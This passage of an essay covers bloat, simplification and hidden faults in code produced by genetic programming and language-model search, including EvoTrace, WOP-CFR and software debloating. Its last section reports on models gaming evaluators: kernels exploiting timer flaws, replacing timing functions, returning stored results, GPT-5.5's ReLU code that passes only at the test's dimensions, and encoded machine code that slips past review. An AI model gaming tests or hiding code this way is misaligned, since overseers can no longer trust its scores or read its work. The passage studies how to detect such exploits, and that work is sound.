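The mean size is 25 and the mean score is 7. The covariance of size and score is 20, so without a penalty the mean size should rise by 20/7, or about 2.9, in one generation. The variance of the sizes is 125, so the penalty per unit of size, *c*, is 20/125 = 0.16. With that penalty, the expected size of a parent is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 25, the same as the current mean. Selection still favours good programs, because the parents' expected score before the penalty is 7.6, which is above the mean of 7 and close to the 7.7 expected without a penalty.

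The coefficient needs recalculating in every generation because the covariance and variance change. Poli and McPhee found that recalculating it kept the average program size under tight control, even when they set a target that rose and fell during a run. A fixed coefficient is harder to get right. Dabhi and Chaudhary explain that programs still bloat if it is too small, and that the search produces tiny programs that don't work if it is too large. They also describe a cruder method, which gives some of the larger-than-average programs a bad score without running them. This saves computing time but can discard good programs.

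The equation doesn't explain why size and score are related. For programs written as lists of instructions, *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on crossover damage. In its theory, longer programs have lower error on average even when chosen at random, so selection favours them. Some of the early growth may therefore be useful.

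A size penalty can't distinguish useless code from code that the evaluator never exercised. For example, adding the missing check for zero CPU requests to the Borg rule would make the rule longer without improving its score if no job in the simulator made such a request. The penalty would then count against the check just as it would against 0 × (*b* + *s*). Engineers who use size penalties need to include test cases for the rare conditions they care about or keep the checks outside the code that the search can change.

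### When a language model writes the changes

Language models don't swap random branches, so removal bias and crossover bias don't apply to them in their original form. Protection probably matters less too. A model's edit can break a program, but its location isn't random, so a thousand useless lines wouldn't keep it away from the ten useful ones in the same way.

Hitchhiking carries over better because the prompt usually contains whole earlier programs, and a model that edits one may leave most of its lines alone, including the useless ones. Most behaviours can still be produced by more long programs than short ones, although a model's tendencies determine which it writes.

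Those habits add a source of growth that crossover lacks. Crossover leaves the average size unchanged, but a model may add more than it deletes. Price's theorem then has a second term:

expected change in mean size = Cov(*L*, *f*) / mean(*f*) + average change made by the model

The average in the second term gives more weight to programs that are more likely to be selected. In the example with four programs, suppose sizes are in lines and the model adds three lines to every parent. With *c* at 0.16, the parents still average 25 lines, but their children average 28. Holding the size steady would take a larger penalty or a model that adds less code.

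*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured code size during LLM-driven searches. In one of the systems, LLaMEA, the model revises a single parent to produce a single child, so there is no crossover. The code still tended to get longer over the run, especially with GPT-4o. Explanations that depend on crossover can't account for this growth.

Not all of that growth was bloat. More complex programs tended to score better in two of the three tasks, general numerical optimisation and bin packing, but worse in the third, finding short routes through a set of cities. These are correlations, and they varied from one language model to another.

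Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer test in *LLM-Meta-SR*. They used language models to write selection rules for genetic programming, which determine which programs become parents. To control bloat, they asked the model for at most 30 lines and favoured shorter code when choosing which rules to keep. They also removed parts of their system to see what changed. The table compares versions with and without length control. "Advice" means a description in the prompt of what a good selection rule should do. The figures are medians over three runs, except where noted.

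| Model | Advice in prompt | Length control: lines (score) | No length control: lines (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 (0.84) | 80 (0.84) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 (0.75) | 222 (0.75), one run |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 (0.85) | 124 (0.85) |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 (0.81) | 211 (0.80) |

The additional lines didn't improve the score, so they are bloat by definition. The comparison is imperfect because removing length control also meant changing how the system chose which rules survived. Only one of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs without advice or length control finished within 24 hours.

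None of the versions in the table used another feature of the system, which pairs parents that do well on different datasets. The full system, which includes it, scored 0.86 with both models and produced rules of 48 and 47 lines, well above the requested 30. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes exceed a length limit. They describe the surplus code as redundant or non-functional, but line counts alone can't show how much of it did nothing.

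### EvoTrace

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed records of LLM-driven search. Its dataset, EvoTrace, was released in May 2026 and covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four search systems and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles, and the other ten come from programming contests run by the Japanese site AtCoder. The dataset includes the full text of 10,672 programs, with their scores, their parent programs and the prompts that produced them.

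On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program, and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the contest tasks, the median program didn't grow by either measure. The contest runs began with much larger programs, which the models mostly revised in place.

This is very mild compared with Langdon's populations, partly because the programs had less opportunity to grow. The median winning program was only six revisions away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks. Most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. The figures also describe only the best programs, and Ratle and Sebag's experiment showed that those can stay small while others in the population grow.

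The models also wasted effort by putting back code that the search had already deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines repeated lines deleted from the same lineage, typically five iterations earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a line setting a cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared, came back within five iterations, then disappeared and came back again.

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as byte-identical, but they say in an appendix that the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats must be lower. Deleting and restoring the same lines doesn't bloat the program, but it makes the change history less useful to a reviewer. A programmer usually has a reason for restoring a deleted line, whereas the model may restore one simply because it tends to write that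 line.

The specific code in a winning program is also partly a matter of chance. Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and the median one achieved 76% of the original's score. Different code could produce much of the gain, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that every detail of the winning program is necessary.

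Most edits changed numerical constants, although other kinds of edit were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm. A language model classified the edits and agreed well overall with a human who independently labelled 200 of them. The human check failed in only one category, adding or removing an outside library, which had the highest odds ratio, at 3.58.

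To find out how much of the progress was only tuning, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their constants without changing their structure. A language model picked the constants to adjust, usually about six per program. Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, then tried 24 combinations of values, using earlier results to choose later ones. This improved 22 of the 36 programs and made no difference to eight. For the other six, every combination was worse than the original.

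After retuning, 13 of 15 programs matched or beat the final winner of their own run. In the most extreme case, a problem about placing points in a triangle, the full search scored 0.521, while a retuned program from partway through scored 0.886. On mathematical tasks like these, a team could stop the search earlier, tune the constants separately and have fewer structural changes to review. Pelleriti and colleagues haven't reported a similar comparison for the contest tasks.

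For the contest tasks, the evaluator used public tests during the search, but AtCoder judges entries on private ones. The researchers used the private tests as a held-out check on 30 combinations of search system and problem. In nine of them, the public score improved over the run while the private result got worse, by between one and 1,995 points on AtCoder's rating scale.

These programs had overfitted, meaning they had adapted to the particular tests used for scoring. The typical contest program hadn't grown at all, so a limit on length would have been a poor safeguard. Dabhi and Chaudhary had already cited evidence from genetic programming that bloat and overfitting are separate problems, and that fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. It was also impossible to tell from the public score which programs to trust. On one contest problem, two of the search systems improved their public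 scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 points and the other lost 1,610.

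## Experiments on simplifying searched programs

A size penalty discourages programs from growing during a search. Simplification starts from the finished program and removes or rewrites parts of it while keeping the behaviour that matters. Simplification methods differ mainly in how strictly they define "the same behaviour". The strictest require identical output on every possible input, others require it only on the tests, and the loosest require only an equally good score. A looser standard allows more code to be removed, but the shortened program is more likely to behave unexpectedly later.

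### Four methods

Suppose a search returned this long-winded version of the Borg scheduling rule. As before, *c* and *m* are the shares of a machine's free CPU and free memory that a job would take. Every job needs some memory.

```
1  if c = 0 then c = 0.001
2  room = c + m
3  worst = max(c, m)
4  balance = m/c + c/m
5  room = room + 0 × balance
6  return −(room + balance)
```

Line 1 protects the division in line 4 from a job that requests no CPU.

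Algebraic rewriting applies rules that hold for all numbers. Zero times anything is zero, so line 5 can go. A related check removes line 3, because nothing uses its result. As Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, point out, algebraic simplification can't change a program's output on any input. (Computer arithmetic has some exceptions. Zero times infinity, for instance, gives an error value.)

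*DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo et al., 2025) builds a check for unused code into an LLM-driven search for programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite images. Its simplifier first deletes code that doesn't feed into the returned values. It then drops any returned value whose weight in the final estimate is under 5% of the largest, and this second step can change the estimate.

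Subtree replacement compares the parts of a program by their outputs. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) record what every part of a formula produces on each training input. They then replace the largest part that has a smaller equivalent with its smallest equivalent, and repeat until no matches remain. This method can replace *x* + *x* + *x* with 3 × *x* without using any rules of algebra.

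However, the method compares outputs only on the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs for the scheduling rule consist of one job and three machines, with *c* and *m* equal to 0.5 and 0.5 on the first, 0.1 and 0.5 on the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 on the third. On all three, max(*c*, *m*) equals *m*, so the method would treat the two expressions as interchangeable, even though they differ for any job that takes a larger share of the CPU than of the memory.

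Random deletion needs no comparison of parts. It removes something, reruns the tests, and keeps the shorter program if every result is unchanged. On the three machines, the scheduling rule returns −3, −5.8 and −2.5. A run might go like this:

| Attempt | Line removed | Results on the three tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Unchanged | Delete |
| 2 | 4 | Error: "balance" has no value | Restore |
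| 3 | 1 | Unchanged | Delete |
| 4 | 5 | Unchanged | Delete |
| 5 | 2 | Error: "room" has no value | Restore |
| 6 | 6 | No output | Restore |

Lines 2, 4 and 6 remain, and no further deletion can succeed. The program is half as long and passes every test, but it is no longer protected against a job that requests no CPU. Algebraic rewriting would have kept that protection.

Ablation means removing one component and measuring what changes. A person usually decides what counts as a component. A removal can be accepted even if it changes the program's outputs, as long as the score holds up. Ablation on held-out tests, which the search never used for scoring, can reveal components that helped only on the search's own tests.

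### Deleting code from evolved programs

*Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) applies random deletion to programs in Push, a language designed for genetic programming. Push has essentially one syntax rule, that parentheses must balance, so almost any deletion leaves a program that runs. The simplifier removes one or two random items in 80% of steps, and removes the parentheses inside an item in the rest. After 10,000 steps, the programs were reliably smaller on all four test problems. Repeated runs on the same program could end at different sizes, because an early deletion affects which later ones are possible.

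Helmuth and colleagues then tested how simplification affects a program's answers on new inputs. They started with about 900 evolved programs that had passed every training case on 24 introductory programming problems. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five variants of the method, then ran the results on held-out tests. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

The share of programs that passed all the held-out tests rose from 65% before simplification to 76% after it. Simplified versions passed for 34% of the programs that had failed and failed for 1.3% of those that had passed. The five variants did about equally well.

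The improvement is possible only because random deletion can change what a program does on inputs outside the training set. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that large programs contain special cases fitted to individual tests. For example, the packing formula switched away from best fit when small items arrived. Random deletion, checked against a list without such items, would remove that switch. Consistent with this explanation, most of the repaired programs had become very short, with fewer than about 25 instructions and blocks.

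The 1.3% failure rate is an average, and the rate varies widely between programs. On a problem called Double Letters, five of the six evolved programs still passed the held-out tests after every simplification. With one variant of the method, the sixth passed after only 37 of 100 simplifications. An engineer with a single program to simplify doesn't know whether it is like the first five or the sixth. Simplifying it many times and comparing the simplified versions' outputs on new inputs would help, since differences would show where the tests don't determine what the program should do.

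Some Push code affects a program's answer even though it never runs. A program can use the count of instructions waiting to run in its calculation, so deleting one of them changes the answer. Two of the variants therefore replace some instructions with blanks, which keep the count the same.

Banzhaf and Bakurov measured how much of an evolved formula is active. They ran genetic programming on five prediction problems, including house prices and the strength of concrete, with 100 formulas evolving for 100 generations and no limit on size. Replacing parts only where the outputs matched to five decimal places made the formulas two to three times smaller on average and left the error on held-out data almost the same. When they also accepted near matches, the formulas became 10 to 20 times smaller.

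The smaller reduction is more relevant than the larger one, because engineers deploy the best formula and near matches made the best formulas worse. Near matches did lower the average error of the population, but the population contained many poor formulas. In one example, exact matching removed a branch multiplied by zero, while the rougher settings reduced the whole formula to a single input or constant.

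### From VAD-CFR to WOP-CFR

These experiments used traditional genetic programming. The most detailed evidence on LLM-driven search comes from *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that solve games with hidden information, such as poker.

The search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). A CFR program plays a game against itself for many rounds. At each decision, it calculates the regret for each alternative move, meaning how much better that move would have done. It keeps a running total of regret for each move and favours moves with large positive totals. Its final strategy is an average of those it used during the rounds. Exploitability is how much players could gain, on average, by switching from that final strategy to the best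 reply against it.

AlphaEvolve scored candidates on four small games and produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. Li and colleagues tested it on those four games and 14 held-out ones. On 15 of the 18, it had lower exploitability than every human-designed algorithm they compared it with. Its code runs to several pages. After removing components one at a time, they cut it to about two dozen lines and called the result WOP-CFR.

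They report differences in exploitability as base-10 logarithms. WOP-CFR's score of −0.802 on the training games means its exploitability was 10^0.802, or about 6.3, times that of VAD-CFR. Its score of +0.119 on the held-out games means its exploitability was 24% lower than VAD-CFR's. The table converts all the scores to ratios, with VAD-CFR as 1 and higher numbers worse.

| Version | Training games | Held-out games |
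|---|---|---|
| VAD-CFR without warm start | 180,000 | 101 |
| VAD-CFR without asymmetric discounting | 15,600 | 11.6 |
| VAD-CFR without optimistic prediction | 10.7 million | 8.0 |
| VAD-CFR without regret boost | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| VAD-CFR without volatility tracking | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| WOP-CFR | 6.3 | 0.76 |

The ratios are enormous because VAD-CFR's exploitability on some training games is so close to zero that even a small error is many times larger.

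The first three components in the table proved essential, and WOP-CFR keeps them. The warm start leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, so poor early strategies don't affect the answer. Asymmetric discounting shrinks negative regret totals to almost nothing within a few rounds but barely reduces positive ones. Optimistic prediction chooses the next strategy from a forecast of the totals that gives extra weight to the latest regrets.

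Volatility tracking, which gave VAD-CFR its name, hardly mattered on the held-out games. Removing only the boost, which adds 10% to positive regrets, raised exploitability on those games by 60%, yet WOP-CFR also lacks the boost and beats the original on them. The effect of a component evidently depends on what else is in the program, so removing parts one at a time can be a misleading guide to the effect of removing several at once.

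The held-out gain is less certain than the loss on the training games. Li and colleagues used held-out scores to help decide which components to keep, so those games were no longer an independent test of the shorter version. Eleven of the 14 held-out games are also variants of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, the families used in training. Across all 18 games, WOP-CFR's exploitability was 18% higher than VAD-CFR's. WOP-CFR's main advantage is that it performs nearly as well with far less code. All of these results come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

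A held-out test can also share a hidden assumption with the training tests. Every game ran for 1,000 rounds, and the warm start takes up the first 500, so a WOP-CFR run stopped after 400 rounds would have no average strategy. Testing more games at the same length would not have revealed this problem, but a shorter run would have.

The second algorithm in the study, SHOR-PSRO, builds up a collection of strategies and decides how to mix them. It used one mixing method during training and another to measure the result. Using the training method for both lowered exploitability by 40% on the training games, so this added complexity was unhelpful even on the games the search had used for scoring.

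All of this is research code for solving small games, and no public service depends on it. The researchers could also calculate exploitability exactly, but nobody can do the same for a scheduling rule's performance on next month's jobs.

### Guards against rare events

A guard, such as the first line of the scheduling rule, is code that acts only when something unusual happens. The main danger of simplifying infrastructure code is that it can remove a guard, because a guard looks just like an intron if the tests used for simplification never trigger the unusual event.

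The best measurements come from software debloating, which strips unwanted features from ordinary programs. Like Push simplification, some debloating tools repeatedly delete something, run the tests, and keep the deletion if the tests pass. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, checked such tools against human judgment. For each of 11 programs, including the standard Unix tools for deleting files and sorting text, two researchers independently worked out by hand which code a chosen feature needed. The two agreed closely, and the team compared their versions with the output of seven tools.

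| Tool | How it decides what to cut | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Deletes code while tests pass | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Blade | Deletes code while tests pass | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
| Cov | Keeps code that ran during tests | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
| Cov_A | As Cov, plus related code found by analysis | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
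| Trimmer | Analyses the code without tests | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
| LMCAS | Analyses the code without tests | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| Occam | Analyses the code without tests | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

One of Blade's deletions caused Blade to crash before it finished. Every Unix directory lists itself and its parent among its contents, and the file-deletion program has a guard that skips these two entries so that it stays inside the directory it is deleting. Blade removed the guard and tested the altered program, which deleted a system directory that Blade needed.

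Other losses were harder to notice. Blade removed the locks that stop parallel parts of the sorting program from changing the same data at once. Without them, the program can pass its tests and still fail under heavy load. Three tools removed the code that makes a duplicate-line filter stop on invalid input, so such input could then send it into an endless loop.

More tests would catch the last of these faults. Bilal and colleagues argue that they wouldn't catch all of them, because test suites vary a program's inputs but not its environment. For example, some code in the program for creating directories runs only when the operating system refuses to create one, perhaps because the disk has failed. Engineers can simulate such failures, a technique called fault injection, but they have to think of each one first. Timing faults are even harder to produce on demand.

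The 71% and 73% figures probably overstate the risk for searched code, because people wrote those programs and most of the guards had a purpose, whereas a searched program may contain a lot of junk. But the 1.3% figure from the Push experiments could understate the risk. The held-out tests came from the same kind of generator as the training cases, so deleting a guard would count as a failure only if one of those tests would have triggered it.

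Recent tools use a language model to choose which code to cut. In *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model proposes edits and a checker rejects those that break a required property. When every attempt started in a fresh session, the model wasted much of its budget on edits that the checker had already rejected. The models studied by Pelleriti and colleagues similarly kept restoring deleted lines. A model might well recognise a guard against a rare event and keep it. If the model deletes the guard, the checker will accept the deletion unless the required property covers that event.

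Replacing suspicious code is safer than deleting it. *SoK* (2024), a review of debloating research, describes a tool called Carve that sometimes inserts code to stop the program before it reaches a part the cuts made unsafe. In a scheduler, engineers could replace a suspected intron with a line that falls back on an older rule and records an alert, which would show that the code was not an intron.

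### Why no tool can always tell

Ideally, a tool would check whether the long program and the short one give the same output for every input. No tool can do this for all programs, and the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose a tool could determine whether any two programs agree on every input. For any program R, we could write a program A that receives a number *n*, runs R for *n* steps, and returns 1 if R has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Program B always returns 0. If R never finishes, A and B agree on every input. If R finishes after ten billion steps, they agree until *n* reaches ten billion and differ from then on. The tool could therefore determine whether R ever finishes by comparing A with B.

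Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer.

The same argument applies to introns. The guard in A that returns 1 is inert on every input only if R never finishes, so no general procedure can identify all the code that is safe to remove.

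Real computers limit the size of inputs, so a program can in principle be checked on every possible input, but this is feasible only for small cases, such as the logic circuit in Langdon's experiments. The scheduling rule takes two numbers. If each is 64 bits long, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

A tool that must never remove needed code therefore has to keep anything it can't prove unnecessary. This fits the last three rows of the debloating table, where the tools removed little or no needed code from most programs but kept most of the unneeded code. Tools that rely on tests make the opposite mistake of removing needed code, because testing can prove that two programs differ but can't prove that they are the same unless it covers every input.

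No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but people can often settle a particular case. Engineers have proved equivalence for some cryptographic code, for instance. In VAD-CFR, simple arithmetic can settle the question for two guards. One prevents a weighting factor from falling below 0.1. With the published settings, the factor is the square root of a number that is never less than 1, so this guard never acts and is safe to delete.

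The other guard prevents a running total of regret from falling below −20. Each round at least halves a negative total before adding the new regret, so the total can never fall further below zero than twice the largest regret from a single round. The guard therefore has an effect only if a single regret can exceed 10 in magnitude, which makes it an intron in games with small stakes but perhaps not in games with large ones. WOP-CFR omits it, and Li and colleagues don't list it among the components they tested separately.

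### Whether shorter code is easier to understand

Researchers who simplify programs tend to assume that the result is easier to understand. Banzhaf and Bakurov write that their reduced formulas are much easier to interpret, and Li and colleagues call WOP-CFR "highly interpretable", but neither team tested its claim on readers.

Removing real introns, such as lines 3 and 5 of the scheduling rule, saves a reviewer from having to rule them out. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. The packing rule c14 is shorter than c12 but much harder to follow, and AlphaDev's sorting shortcut saved an instruction by relying on an unstated condition. Deleting a guard can also hide a condition from the reviewer. The guard on the first line of the scheduling rule was the only sign that a job might request no CPU.

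How the code is shortened may also matter. Li and colleagues had to identify the components of VAD-CFR and work out what each one did before choosing among them, so they ended up with an explanation of the program. Ten thousand random deletions can shorten a program without anyone studying how it works.

Short code makes an explanation easier to check. Li and colleagues write that the multiplier for negative totals "rapidly decays toward zero", but in WOP-CFR the multiplier in round *t* is *t*^−0.1 / (*t*^−0.1 + 1), which falls only from 0.5 in the first round to 0.33 in the thousandth. Past negative totals still lose their influence quickly, because the program multiplies them by a half or less in every round. A reader can check this with a calculator in a minute. It is harder to find out why an exponent of −0.1 works well, because Li and colleagues chose the combination of components based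 on experimental results and have no proof that WOP-CFR converges to a solution.

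## Tests that wrong code has passed

The search that produces code and a simplifier that deletes code until a test fails are both only as safe as their tests. Hidden behaviour is what code does in conditions that neither its tests nor its readers covered.

Most of the measurements come from GPU kernels, but the paper on Vulcan, a system that searches for cache policies, reports faults in cache policies too. Kernels should be easy to check, because the evaluator can usually compare a kernel's output with that of the slower routine it replaces.

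### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

| Kind | What happens | Evidence in searched or model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Error on untested inputs | Results are wrong or poor on inputs unlike the tests | Common |
| Dependence on the test machine | The code relies on some property of the hardware or software used for testing | Clear in one evolved circuit; in kernels, mostly a matter of speed |
| Evaluator exploit | The code earns a high score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended work | Common |
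| Deliberate insertion | A person or a model plants behaviour that is meant to go unnoticed and take effect later | Feared; none of the kernel studies reports a confirmed case |

The packing rule that did badly on short streams and the EvoTrace programs that did worse on private tests both made errors on untested inputs.

In 2024 an engineer discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package used across Linux systems, had hidden a backdoor in it. Someone could also plant harmful lines in searched code through the starting program or the evaluator, and a language model could in principle write such lines itself. This is a greater worry than in ordinary software because odd lines are normal in searched code, so a planted one would attract less attention.

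### Two early cases

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs bugs by altering a program until it passes its tests. A 2012 paper reported that it had fixed 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. Most did not even produce correct outputs on the test inputs, but had been accepted because of errors in the software that evaluated them.

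According to the supplementary material, most of the accepted patches only deleted functionality. Deletion can satisfy a weak test, since a feature that no longer exists can't crash. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which only deletes functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as any of the other three systems. More tests would have exposed some of the bad patches, but not those that were accepted despite failing a test.

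The best-known case of dependence on a test machine is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved in 1996 directly on a chip that software can rewire. The evaluator scored each candidate on how well the real chip distinguished a low tone from a high one. A few cells in the final design had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer working from the wiring diagram would have dismissed them as introns. Yet Thompson found that holding these cells at a fixed value made the circuit perform worse, apparently because they influenced their neighbours through some physical effect. The design also worked less well in another part of the same chip.

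Software has more protection from such effects, because processors are built to give the same result despite small physical differences, but a kernel's speed can still vary with the hardware. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast kernels for one type of Nvidia GPU, the A100. The median kernel ran 1.42 times as fast as the original code on the A100 and 1.18 to 1.34 times as fast on four other types. Most of the gain usually carried over, but a team that bought one of the other types based on the A100 figure would get a smaller speedup than it expected.

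### Kernels that fooled their evaluators

CUDA-L1 used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a working routine in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the model has to write a faster kernel. Li and colleagues rewarded the model for speed and showed it earlier kernels with their scores. In their initial implementation, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timing. A GPU takes work from several queues, but the timer measured only the main one, so work in another queue appeared to take no time. The reported average speedup was 18 times. After the team closed this and other loopholes, the trained model's average speedup was 3.12 times.

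These kernels could still produce the right answers, because the evaluator waited for all the queues to finish before it checked the output. An application might not wait, so its next step could read a result that the kernel was still calculating. The kernel would then cause wrong answers as well as false timings.

Other kernels made the task smaller, returned stored results, or postponed the calculation until the timer had stopped. Stored results should have failed the correctness check, but a few were close enough to the right answer to pass. Li and colleagues credit users on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with detecting the postponed calculations.

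In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted exploits by Nvidia's own optimisation agents on 235 kernel problems. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the code did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task specified | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions that the evaluator used for timing | 134 | 3.3% |
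| Put work in a queue that the timer did not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned stored results | 67 | 1.6% |

Reduced precision is the most common class of exploit and also the most debatable. Lower-precision arithmetic is faster, and Lin and colleagues allow it when the results stay within tight limits. An engineer might accept it in one application and reject it in another, but would not accept a kernel that rewrites the timer in any application. The 14.5% figure also depends on the detectors, and Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many exploits the detectors missed or how many sound kernels they flagged.

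Some exploits may have been accidents. One kernel calculated the right answer on its first run and then did nothing during the timed repeats, because the code did not specify which queue a library should use. Such a bug registers as an enormous speedup, so a search keeps it just as it would keep a deliberate trick.

The 82 in 250 figure covers kernels from a model trained on the flawed timings, while the 14.5% figure covers every submission the agents made. Exploits can be much more common among winners than among candidates. If 1% of candidates use an exploit and outscore every candidate that doesn't, and a search keeps the best of 100 independent candidates, the chance that the winner uses an exploit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

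Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe a different problem, fake kernels, which they saw while training a model at the company Makora. Some kernels only added zero to a number, some produced output that nothing used, and some never ran because they depended on a condition that was never met. A standard library routine did the actual computation. Such code may return correct answers, but it misleads a reviewer about which part of the program produces them. The paper lists six kinds of fake kernel but doesn't say how often each occurred.

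### The kernel that returned its input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case. It involves ReLU, a basic neural network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. KernelBench tested ReLU code on a 4,096 by 393,216 grid of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the test never checked whether the code handled negative numbers correctly.

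OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that checked the dimensions of the grid. If they exactly matched those in the test, the code returned the input unchanged. Otherwise, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

| Input number | Correct output | Output at the test's dimensions | Output at other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

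The test had no negative numbers, so the code passed, and because it did almost no work, the evaluator scored it as 374 times faster than PyTorch. The fault appears only when a grid has the test's dimensions and contains a negative number. More random grids from the same generator would not have exposed it, however many were run, and neither would grids of other sizes, which the code handled correctly.

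Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the inputs' dimensions and changed their values. They ran each kernel with the original values, with values three times as large, with values a hundredth as large, and with the signs reversed. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven language models had written a kernel that passed the standard test but failed at least one of these runs. Twenty-six of the 35 problems were among the 100 simplest. The risk for any one kernel was lower than 35 in 250, because a problem counted if even one model failed on it.

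Some of these failures were mistakes rather than exploits. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, an old mistake that human programmers also make. The formula needs only one pass through the data but can lose accuracy to rounding. The kernel was accurate to within 0.0001 on the standard inputs but off by as much as 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

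Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU code deliberate because its condition matches the test exactly and its other branch is correct. The prompt had included the code that generated the test inputs, so the model had the information needed to write that condition. There is good evidence that the code was meant to pass the test, but nothing in the code suggests that it was meant to plant a fault for later use.

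Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained encoded machine code that a reviewer can't read, and loaded it when the program ran. Lin and colleagues describe this as a way around source review. The case is harder to judge because they don't say how many submissions did it or what the concealed code did. Whatever the motive, a company can't oversee such code by reading it, which is reason enough to refuse it.

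An enormous speedup can come from correct code rather than cheating. In three KernelBench problems, the specified steps cancel out, so the answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned zeros, which was correct for every valid input and ran up to 235 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues dropped those problems because the fault lay in the specification.

### What fresh inputs miss

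Li and colleagues checked each kernel on 1,000 random inputs where earlier work had used five. More inputs are more likely to catch rare errors, but they can't reveal a fault that no input from the generator would trigger. Varying the kind of input helps more, though it can still miss faults.

After the tests with altered values, Zhang and colleagues still had 453 kernels that ran faster than PyTorch. They asked two language models to read the code of each one. Both models flagged the same six, four of which were judged to be real exploits in a manual review.

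One of the four kernels calculated a hinge loss, a measure of how far predictions are from their targets. The calculation multiplies each prediction by its target, subtracts the product from 1, replaces negative results with zero, and averages the results. The kernel matched targets to rows instead of columns. Suppose the predictions are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row and 0.8 and 0.2 in the second, with a target of +1 for the first column and −1 for the second. The correct terms are 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, which average 0.65. The kernel's terms are 0.1, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.2, which average 1.0.

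In the benchmark, the grid had about a billion random entries unrelated to the targets, so both ways of matching gave almost the same average. None of the four input versions changed that. Real predictions are supposed to be related to their targets, so the kernel would give wrong results in its intended use.

Another of the four replaced a length calculation with a constant, which is correct only when every group in the data has at least one meaningful entry. A third stops multiplying a running product once it reaches zero. It is doubtful that this is an exploit, because in ordinary arithmetic every later product would also be zero. GPT-5.5, one of the two judges, objected only that the code would miss infinities or error values later in the data.

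The count of four leaves out eight kernels that only one of the judges flagged. They used incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the permitted error on all the tests. Zhang and colleagues were looking for exploits, but a company that runs a kernel needs to know about honest mistakes too. With these eight included, about a dozen of the 453 kernels were wrong, a little under 3%. The other judge alone flagged another 34, mostly for how they handled error values and other edge cases.

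Hiding the test inputs from the model is a further defence. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs and dimensions from the prompt and regenerated the kernels that had contained exploits, the exploits disappeared. However, hiding the dimensions will also sacrifice some real speed gains, because a good kernel often depends on knowing them in advance. One legitimate kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it was built for exactly 64 channels.

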